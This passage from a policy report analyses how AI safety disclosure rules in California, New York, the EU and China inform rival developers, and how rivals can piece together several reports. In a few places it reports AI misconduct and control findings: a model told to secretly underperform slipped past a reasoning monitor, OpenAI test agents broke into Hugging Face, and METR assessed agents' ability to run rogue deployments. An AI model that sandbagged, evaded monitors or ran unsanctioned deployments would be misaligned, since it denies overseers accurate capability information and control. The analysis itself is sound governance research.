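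Narrower bands can also reveal more alarming news. Before any disclosure, two developers placed at random in the four-order range would be 23 months apart on average, at fivefold annual growth. If both are in the same one-order band, the expected gap falls to less than six months. If both are in the same half-order band, it falls to less than three. Half-order bands put two developers together half as often as one-order bands, but when they do, each learns that the other is very close. In a highly decisive race, this news is the most likely to make them cut safety.

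Wide bands reveal too little to developers trying to pace each other. A developer could break an agreement soon after entering a band one order of magnitude wide, then develop in secret for many months before its reported band changed. A yes-or-no statement on compliance would be more useful to these developers.

### Summaries and redactions

SB 53 uses summaries for both public and confidential reports. A large developer can include its public summaries in a system card, the long technical document that companies usually publish with a new model. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the state encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

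The statute doesn't say how detailed a report must be, so a developer could write that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable, without naming the tests. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the law, and a reader couldn't tell whether the developer had left out anything important.

A redaction at least leaves a visible gap, and the developer must keep the full text, which preserves evidence for a later investigation. But the explanation required for a redaction can inform competitors. If a company redacted a passage about how well its model automates AI research and cited trade secrets, competitors would conclude that it had something worth protecting. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to explain a redaction only as far as the reasons for it permit. A regulator could go further and provide standard wording for each ground,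 so that readers learn only the ground from the explanation.

### Aggregation among a few companies

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must produce a similar annual account of whistleblower reports.

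Aggregation, which works well for a population of thousands, works badly for a handful of companies. Suppose five developers have to report and the office lists one incident. An outsider with no other information has a one-in-five chance of naming the right company. Each of the four uninvolved companies can rule itself out, so its chance is one in four. If the office adds that the incident arose from internal use, which is one of the questions on its reporting form, people in the industry may need very little else to identify the developer.

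Statistical agencies often refuse to publish totals from fewer than three firms, because if there are only two, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Even in a larger group, each member can learn something about the others. If a state published the combined training compute of five developers as 8 × 10^26 operations, a developer that used 10^26 would know that the other four averaged 1.75 × 10^26, so at least one of them used more than it did.

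California will aggregate incidents into an anonymous yearly count. Incidents are a much weaker sign of which developer is ahead than compute is, so the anonymity mostly protects a company's reputation. That can encourage honest reporting, but a yearly count does little to help other developers prevent the same accident.

### Named risk levels

A named level reports danger as a band. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can be below "High" in cybersecurity, at "High" or at "Critical". With three possible answers, the level carries at most about 1.6 bits. But a rival can learn much more from it than from a compute band of the same size, because the definitions are public. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of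 attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

A report can also reveal when a model may have reached a capability level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. Rivals therefore learned the exact day OpenAI decided its model might have reached that level, almost four weeks before the release on 3 September. SB 53 requires a public report only at deployment, so OpenAI gave this warning voluntarily. Security teams elsewhere could use it to prepare, and competitors could use it to judge how far ahead OpenAI was.

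Anthropic uses CB-1 for models that could significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for help with new and more dangerous ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the CB-2 threat differently from before. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic used to ask whether a model could significantly help threat actors, and now asks whether it could replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. He thinks this weakens the policy because the new level is strictly harder to reach. He also objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in the policy itself.

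Readers who compare a company's levels over time need to know when a level's definition changes, because "not reached" can then describe a more dangerous model than before. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A law could also require the developer to apply both the old and new definitions to its next model, so that readers could see whether the change affected the result.

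### What companies disclose beyond the minimum

The Astra card contains far more than a Californian release report has to.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires a large developer to publish at release | What OpenAI published about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Summaries of its risk assessments and their results | Risk levels, exact test scores and, for many tests, the score it treats as a warning sign |
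| Outside testers | The extent of their involvement | The names of several testers and their findings, including unfavourable ones |
| Safeguards | A summary of other steps taken under its framework | Success rates against attempts to get round the model's refusals, and a description of its monitoring |
| Use inside the company | Nothing | Encrypted copies of the model, restricted early access and a pause on work that didn't meet the new rules |
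| Comparison with its earlier models | Nothing | Scores for Astra beside those for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Training compute, parameters and training dates | Nothing | None of these in the section on data and training |

OpenAI reported exact scores for Astra's capabilities. Astra solved 99.2 percent of the problems in one test of reverse engineering (working out how software operates without its source code), compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 55.8 percent on a virology test, compared with the 31 percent that OpenAI uses to represent a strong human expert. But the company described its training data and methods in two short paragraphs, mostly in general terms.

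The detail on testing still lets a rival infer the latest possible date of Astra's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data ends. OpenAI wrote that it had built one cybersecurity test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the cutoff, so the cutoff was no later than June.

Anthropic's summaries rely more on comparisons between its own models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable model on general release. This gives an upper limit but no number, though rivals could buy access to Fable 5 and measure the limit. In the May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that the model did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable one. Competitors could conclude that the company had at least one other model that was as strong or stronger. SB 53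 does not require either comparison.

A competitor can't learn everything these cards disclose by testing a rival's model on release day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of the same model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI likewise planned to give only a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. In these fields, a competitor may learn more from the published results than from using the product.

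Comparing the law with the cards suggests that compulsory detail would matter most for facts developers don't already publish. They already publish exact capability scores, so requiring those would give rivals little new information. OpenAI's data and training section doesn't disclose Astra's compute, size or training dates, so requiring them would give competitors new information, even if the law allowed ranges.

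### The cost of vague reports

The first European training summaries show what can go wrong when providers answer in their own words. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for summaries in January 2026, before the Commission could enforce the duty to publish them. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored, on up to 242 points, four summaries from smaller developers and a similar file from Microsoft that didn't claim to be the required summary.

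The best file, for the Swiss Apertus models, scored 93 percent for transparency, while Microsoft's scored 33 percent. Where the template asks about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question.

The scores come from a small sample, and the method counts optional answers, so a low score doesn't prove a breach of the law. Blankvoort and colleagues also found that the free-text format made assessment harder, and that developers using the same template still produced documents in different forms. A more structured template would have made assessment much easier. A fixed set of bands may therefore be more useful than paragraphs of description to a regulator comparing dozens of models, even if each band contains less information.

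Exact figures also let a regulator check them against each other. If a provider tells the AI Office that it trained a model using 200,000 days of H100 chip time, the training can't have used more than about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, the most those chips could do at peak speed, so a claim of 6 × 10^25 would be wrong. An authority couldn't run this check if it knew only the order of magnitude of the number of operations and that training had taken three to six months.

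The standard reply is to give exact figures to the authority and bands to the public, and the European documentation form already separates readers in this way. This works for the regulator if it asks for the figures, has the staff to analyse them and keeps them secret, but outside researchers still cannot verify anything. The authority could partly address this by confirming publicly that it had checked a developer's band against the exact number.

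Precision doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI warned that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to secretly underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, the company probably couldn't reliably catch it, which a regulator needs to know as much as the scores.

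### Deciding what to publish in detail

The finding about underperformance has high safety value but reveals fairly little about which developer is ahead. The same is true of much of what outsiders need. They can judge a company's safeguards from how often its model resists attacks and who monitors it. To judge its test methods, they need to know the questions and how well human experts did on them. Incident reports are useful mainly for learning what caused a failure and how it was fixed. A law can require developers to publish all of this in detail.

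There are exceptions. Disclosing stronger safeguards for an unreleased model suggests that the model is unusually capable, so those details should stay confidential until the model is released. A developer may have to describe what a model did in an incident report, which can reveal an ability nobody outside the company knew about. Security details can also help attackers, which is a reason for confidentiality unrelated to the race.

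Capability results are useful to both regulators and competitors. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning, which matters because monitors rely on reading that reasoning. It estimated the difficulty at about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. A regulator can learn from this result that oversight is weaker, and a competitor can learn how much better the new model is. For results like this, exact scores should go to the regulator early and to the public at release. If the public needs earlier warning, a capability level instead of an exact score is usually enough.

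Public readers learn little from training compute, parameter counts and planned dates except how far ahead a developer is. An authority can use these details to decide whom to regulate and to check the other information it receives, without publishing them.

OpenAI's statement that Astra is below "High" in AI self-improvement is harder to classify as public or confidential. It reassures the public, but it also tells competitors that OpenAI's models don't yet speed up its research as much as that level describes. If such statements are optional, a company that has always said "below High" will reveal a change as soon as it stops saying so. Lawmakers who want this level kept confidential should therefore require every developer to leave it out of public reports from the start.

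## China's filing and registration systems as disclosure

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), learns much more about an AI service than it tells the public. Before a company opens a chatbot to Chinese users, it has to submit its own security assessment and a set of test questions to the CAC, and let officials try the model. The CAC then publishes little more than the name of the service, the company, the province and the date.

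### Two systems and a lighter route

The older system is the algorithm registry. China created it with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what appears in a feed or search results. Since March 2022, providers have had to file with the registry if their service has "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", which roughly means it can shape what people think or move them to act together.

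A provider must file within 10 working days after its service starts. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes this deadline as a sign that the regulator initially wanted a record of running services, not a licence to launch them. Bit Wise reviewed the official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

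In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the registry to synthetic media, such as artificial voices, images and virtual people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that both the companies that run these services and the companies that supply the technology must file. One model can therefore appear twice. For example, Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for the products it sells to businesses.

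The newer system came with the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. Article 17 only repeats the earlier duties to file and to carry out a security assessment, but in practice the CAC built a second, much stricter procedure alongside the registry. Lawyers at Fangda Partners call the result a "dual filing" requirement, in which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

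If a company's product directly calls someone else's model that has already been through the filing, the company only has to register the product with the local office.

| | Algorithm registry | Generative AI filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Providers of recommendation and synthetic media services, and suppliers of synthetic media technology | Providers of public generative AI services with their own model | Providers whose product directly calls a filed model |
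| When | Within 10 working days of starting the service | Before launch | Before launch |
| What the authorities do | Mostly a formality | Test the model and ask for changes | Check the product, relying on the model's own filing |
| Usual time | Short | 2 to 5 months | 2 to 3 months |

Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of the published records, gives the times for the two newer procedures. In February 2026, Beijing's city government claimed a shorter average of two months after it began guiding companies individually (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)).

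### Who has to file

None of these duties depends on training compute. A company could train a model with 10^27 operations and use it only in its own laboratories without filing anything, but IKEA had to file the assistant that recommends furniture in its Chinese shopping app. The Interim Measures exclude research and any use that does not offer generative AI to the public in China, so they normally don't cover a chatbot used only by a company's own staff.

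The Measures don't define "the public", which makes services for businesses hard to classify. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reports in *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026) that some lawyers think a service for a few named corporate clients falls outside the rules if only the clients' staff use it. Others think that a standard product on sale to any business is public. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes interpret "the public" to include users of products meant only for companies.

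The line between filing and registration is also unclear. A company can write prompts for a filed model or connect it to a database of its own documents and still only need to register. If it substantially retrains the model, or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers, it probably has to file. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a 2026 legal guide, notes that the public rules set no figure for how much fine-tuning counts. For a similar question, the European Commission uses a threshold based on a share of the original training compute, which is easier to apply but, like any compute test, easier to game.

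Foreign companies have to go through a Chinese subsidiary. Mercedes-Benz did so for a car assistant that runs on a ByteDance model, and Siemens filed its own model in December 2025. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against a service based abroad that breaks the rules.

### What the regulator receives

A company usually begins with the algorithm registry. The stricter filing follows if its product is a public generative service, though Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the company or the CAC starts it. For this filing, the company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement with users, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

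A company filing a model must also create accounts through which the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can test the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always try again, but some may repeat this process for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies are stuck in testing.

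The CAC completed Apple's filing on 8 July 2026, and the filing number contains the digits 20250616, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). If those digits record the date Apple applied, which is a guess, the process took almost 13 months. The delay could have had causes other than the review.

In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) used screenshots from the registry's user manual to work out what companies had to disclose. Companies had to name each data set they trained on, whether open-source or self-built, and give its source. They also had to state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment as a PDF. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their algorithms or code, though some observers had assumed they did.

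### What the public can read

| System | What the authorities hold | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Names and sources of data sets, use of personal data, security self-assessment | Company, algorithm, date, number, and a short account of how it works and what it is for |
| Generative AI filing | Self-assessment, service agreement, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, results of official tests | Service, company, province, date and number |
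| Application registration | Who runs the product, which model it calls, what it does and how the company keeps it safe | Product, company, date and number; the product must also display the model it uses |

The public descriptions in the algorithm registry are nearly useless to a competitor. Weibo, a social media platform, said it ranks trending topics by the sum of their search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could essentially have guessed this.

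The duty to display the underlying model reveals more. IT之家 reports that in September 2026 the Chinese certificates for recent iPhones gained three filing numbers, one for Apple's own service and two for Alibaba models. Apple's rivals could see from the certificates which supplier it depends on. Alibaba had already announced the partnership, but a smaller company might not want its customers to know whose model it resells.

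### Counts and recent changes

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table adds earlier figures from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

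| End of | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The August figures come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), according to which the totals do not match the number of models or companies. New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 67 a month in September and October 2026. Registrations rose faster, from about 28 a month to 112.

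Enforcement probably explains part of that rise. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI and made missing filings a priority. In one case that Mondaq describes, a company added a question-and-answer feature that called a filed model and assumed the model's filing covered its product. The local office disagreed and made the company correct the omission. The campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, though many of these probably broke other rules.

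The system now covers more kinds of product. In July 2026 the CAC published its first filings for generative AI that runs on phones, and rules on AI that imitates human interaction took effect the same month. One such service had completed its filing by the end of October. A draft revision of China's general rules for internet services, open for comment until 2 August, would require lawfully sourced training data and training in line with "core socialist values" (聯合新聞網's *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管*). The government is speeding up work on a general AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. None of the changes already in force appears to make developers report training compute or dangerous capabilities.

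### What a rival can learn

The lists are most useful as a sign that a release is coming. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed its filing for phones, along with services from Huawei, Xiaomi and others (Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*). Apple had given no launch date. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Alibaba later said its features within the service would reach users in December. Other phone makers therefore knew about five months before those features were due that Apple had cleared the main legal obstacle.

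Rivals can also learn of a filing late. The CAC's notice of 20 November covers September and October, so a service that completed its filing on 1 September might not have appeared in a CAC notice until 80 days later. Provincial offices publish on a rolling basis, so rivals that follow them will usually know sooner. For example, Shanghai's office announced on 9 November that Apple had registered its service for tablets and laptops.

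A rival also learns something about how independent a company is, because a filing usually means the company controls its own model and a registration means it relies on someone else's. Neither shows how good the model is.

The lists stop being informative about leading developers after their first entry. Qian found that developers almost never refile when they update a model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share a single entry. The releases that worry competitors most can therefore go unrecorded. The lists also omit models used only within a company, military systems and services offered only abroad.

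Two developers therefore can't learn from the lists that they are nearly level, so the lists are harmless in a highly decisive race. They are also useless for pacing, because a developer could break an agreement to slow down, use the stronger model in its own research for a year, and then release it as an update under the old filing number.

The lists could still mislead a developer about how many rivals it has. Reading 1,245 filings as 1,245 competitors would be a large overestimate, since the real contenders are probably a few dozen companies at most. That could matter because, in the versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams can't see each other's capability, each team takes fewer precautions as the number of teams grows.

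### What analysts have made of the lists

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* gathered 3,739 records up to April 2025, of which 3,234 were synthetic media algorithms and 505 were generative AI services. The records listed 2,353 company names, which the consultancy rounded down to about 2,000 companies to allow for subsidiaries. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three. Trivium took this as proof that the number of entries is a poor measure of innovation.

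To find the more serious developers, Trivium picked out the 1,104 tools that companies offered to other businesses, which came from roughly 650 companies. Selling access to other businesses is a reasonable first filter, but it doesn't show that a company's technology is advanced. Trivium also estimated that organisations with ties to the state held about 22 percent of the entries. That figure includes companies in which a state fund owns only a small stake, and it comes from automated searches that Trivium only partly checked.

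Qian used more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 to argue more broadly that private companies, not the state, drive development. She also argues that leading developers are pursuing specialised products instead of converging on ever larger language models. Her account contradicts the common view that China is in a state-backed sprint to match American AI.

The evidence for private leadership is fairly good, because the lists name the companies, but the evidence against a race is weaker. Trivium used many of the same records and concluded that competition was still concentrated on core technology, which it put at 54 percent of entries. The difference seems to come largely from classification, since Trivium counted image, voice and video generators as core technology and Qian treated them as specialised products. The one-line descriptions in the records are not enough to settle which is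 right. The lists also can't show a race conducted mainly through updates and unreleased models, and Qian warns that they miss developers' work on improving their models.

Qian found that deployments of existing models surged in the records about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and newly developed models surged about six months after the release. Allowing for the time that approval takes, this fits reports that companies rushed to respond. Rivals reacted to a public release that they could test for themselves, and the lists recorded their reaction only afterward.

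Local subsidies and competition between cities also distort the filing counts. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for AI model filings from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and Qian found dozens of cities with similar payments. Some companies may therefore file mainly to collect the money. City governments also advertise their totals. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the municipal government claims 30 percent of the country's filed models.

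### Content control or technical oversight

Most of the evidence suggests the system exists to control content. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called information control a central goal of all three sets of rules. The Interim Measures require chatbots to reflect core socialist values, the filing includes a list of blocked keywords, and every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected the official tests to focus on content. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with model cards, which let readers judge how well a model performs for different groups of people. They argue that the Chinese government reserves that judgement for itself.

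The same researchers also see the beginnings of technical oversight. In 2022 Sheehan and Du described the registry as scaffolding that would help the CAC learn what it didn't know and demand more. Its demands grew, and within two years companies were giving officials access to unreleased models. Scholars disagree about how much power this gives the state. In passages that Bit Wise quotes, Angela Huyue Zhang notes that many companies merely have to register their assessments, while Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something close to a licence by withholding approval until a model satisfied them. The interviews in Bit Wise support Sheehan's view for public chatbots and Zhang's for most other services.

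A government that can hold back a model until it passes a test has more power than California's or New York's laws give their regulators. Whether that power improves safety depends on what the test covers and who runs it. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the volume of filings, and some lawyers said that it had handed the testing to outside firms.

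Political priorities also affect the filing process. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders lean towards control or growth depending on how strong they think the country's technology and economy are. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline the filing and cut its cost to companies. Shorter reviews leave less time for difficult tests.

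The CAC could probably add questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons to its tests without a new law. Rivals would learn nothing from the answers as long as officials kept them private. To cover the models that matter most, the CAC would also have to require a new filing for each major update. The Interim Measures exempt models that stay inside a company, so covering those would require changing the Measures or passing a new law.

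## What rivals can piece together from several reports

Several reports can together reveal a fact that each leaves out. This is called the mosaic effect, and it becomes harder to prevent as more governments write reporting rules with no single office overseeing them all.

The idea comes from American court cases about government secrets. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the CIA's right to review what Victor Marchetti, a former officer, wanted to publish about the agency. The judges reasoned that an item may look trivial to an outsider but matter a great deal to someone who knows the context. In 1978 another court compared intelligence work to building a mosaic when it let the National Security Agency refuse to say whether it had intercepted anti-war activists' messages. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the CIA withhold the names of researchers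 who had worked on its mind-control experiments.

The argument is hard to limit, because almost any fact might help somebody work out the rest. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government used it to justify closing deportation hearings to the press. In 2002 one appeals court accepted the argument and another rejected it, partly because its judges saw no limit to what the argument could cover.

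A developer that opposes a disclosure rule can claim that rivals could combine any item on the form with other facts to infer something it has not disclosed. Drafters should ask the developer to name those other facts, explain how a rival would draw the inference, and show how much the rival would learn beyond what it already knows.

### What rivals know without any law

Competitors can buy access to a released model, test it and compare its price with their own. Public rankings provide some of the same information. On 7 September 2026 the public website of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at the top of its Intelligence Index, with 53 points each. In a highly decisive race, a near-tie is the most dangerous news a developer can receive.

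Large data centres are also hard to hide. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre by power capacity, at about 946 megawatts. Rivals can learn some of the rest from job advertisements, staff who change employers and press leaks.

Companies also volunteer facts that the laws would keep confidential. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

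A rival can't easily tell from these two announcements which company is ahead, because one gives a share of the work and the other gives the length of a task. A law that made both companies publish the same standard measure would remove that uncertainty, even though it would require little more than they already disclose voluntarily.

Rivals can also learn from incidents, because a confidentiality rule for developers' reports does not stop a victim from disclosing an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026), most of the agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days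 before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

A published release date adds nothing to this baseline of what rivals know, and a list of a model's supported languages adds almost nothing, but the start date of a training run would add a good deal.

### Who may pass a report on

| Report | Who receives it | Who else may see it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Anonymised yearly account, from 2027 |
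| California internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Staff with a specific need to know | Nothing |
| New York incident report | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Any governmental entity the office chooses | Anonymised yearly account, from 2028 |
| New York internal-use summary | The same office | Any governmental entity the office chooses | Nothing |
| New York disclosure statement | The same office | Not specified | A list of registered developers |
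| EU notification of a systemic-risk model | European Commission | National authorities; foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement | A list of models |

California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but New York gives its office more freedom to share them. California's law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), requires officials to "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security when they share an incident report, and its sharing provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York's office may share both and "may consider" the same risks, according to the New York State Senate's text of the amending bill, A. 9449.

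The New York office must also consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, who announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review guide. A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports. The frameworks are public, but if the centre needs confidential material for its evaluations, university researchers will also have to keep it secret.

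The New York bill also seems to contain a drafting error. Its records exemption covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the right section, so New York seems to have moved the duty and copied the sentence without updating the reference. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, and New York's records law protects trade secrets separately. Anyone copying the law elsewhere should correct the reference.

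Narayan proposes that New York share the reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. He argues that the state needs no new legislation for this, because the Department of Financial Services is a financial regulator and the RAISE Act lets its office send reports to other governments. Other states could then learn of an incident involving an unreleased model even if they had no frontier AI law.

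The proposal has a legal gap, because New York can exempt a shared report from its own public-records law, but the receiving state's law governs the copy there. Sharing also makes a leak more likely. If each office that held the reports had a 2 percent chance of leaking them in a given year, ten offices would have an 18 percent chance of at least one leak. A platform could reduce that risk by letting other states read reports without keeping copies, and by limiting most states to incident reports, which reveal less about a developer's lead than summaries of internal use.

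Rivals can learn little about the AI race from New York's public register. The state must publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, according to the statute's text, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). A privately held developer's statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. The law forbids the state to publish the contact details in the statements but doesn't say whether it may publish the owners' names. If the state published them, rivals could learn who finances a competitor, but nothing about its models.

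The European list names models, so it changes with each new one. Article 52 of the AI Act doesn't set a date for adding a model or specify what an entry must contain.

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately, so New York's office could in principle become a partner.

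### From four clues to one training run

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 August 2027, and a rival wants to know when training began and how much compute it used. Developers usually test a model before release, so the rival guesses that training ended between 1 May and 1 July 2027. It guesses that training began between 1 November 2026 and 1 April 2027, after the developer finished its previous model.

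The rival then considers the developer's main data centre, which outside analysts estimate draws 500 megawatts. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site could power about 357,000 chips. At half their peak speed, these would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations a day. But the developer may have used only part of the site for this model and run the chips less efficiently, so the rival also calculates a lower figure. A quarter of the site running at 30 percent of peak speed would perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations a day.

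A rival can then use the **EU listing** to estimate when training began. Suppose the Commission added the model to its public list on 1 March, and the rival believes the Commission takes up to four weeks to list a model. The provider had two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that the model would pass the threshold. The rival can infer that the provider learned this between 18 January and 1 March. If the provider estimated the model's compute shortly before training, the run began in the same six weeks.

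Developers publish the **California transparency report** on the day they release the model. It gives the release date, which is already public, and summarizes the risk assessments. Neither adds anything to the rival's estimate unless the developer mentions when it ran its tests.

The rival can't read the New York incident report, but a victim of the incident might go public, as Hugging Face did. If the victim's account shows that employees were already using the model on 10 June, and it was the finished model, then training had ended by that date.

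| What the rival knows | When training began | Length of the run | Compute (× 10^26) | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date and power estimate | 1 November to 1 April | 30 to 242 days | 0.7 to 37 | 54 |
| Also the EU listing date | 18 January to 1 March | 61 to 164 days | 1.4 to 25 | 18 |
| Also the incident | 18 January to 1 March | 61 to 143 days | 1.4 to 22 | 16 |

These are outer limits, and the rival would consider figures near the middle more likely. Even so, it has narrowed the start of training from a five-month window to six weeks and cut its uncertainty about compute by two-thirds.

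The weakest step is estimating training compute from electrical power. The estimate can vary almost sevenfold depending on how much of the site the developer used and how efficiently it ran the chips, and nothing in the reports narrows that range. The rival would also have to guess which chips the site contains, which matters because newer chips do more computation per watt.

The EU listing date narrows the rival's estimate the most, but only if the Commission lists models promptly instead of waiting until release. The incident barely changes the estimate, and it could mislead the rival if employees had been using an early version while training continued.

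There is therefore a specific basis for arguing against publishing the listing date, since rivals could combine it with other disclosures. The same argument would fail against California's release report, because a rival would reach the same estimate without that report.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

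An evaluator with access to a company's internal systems can report on the company's conduct, such as whether it monitors its AI agents properly, without publishing how its capabilities compare with its rivals'. In the pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, so rivals need to learn about conduct from someone they trust.

How much an evaluator's statement reveals depends on its wording. Suppose two companies agree not to exceed a fixed capability level. If the evaluator confirms only that each has stayed below it, neither learns how far below the other is. If it announces that both have reached the limit, they learn that they are level. If a company stops receiving the usual confirmation, its rivals will assume that it has broken the agreement. The companies should therefore decide in advance how the evaluator will announce a delay or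 a dispute.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do without human help, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 after examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR non-public information, including how they used these models internally, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June.

METR mainly examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

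The evidence came from several kinds of test and record:

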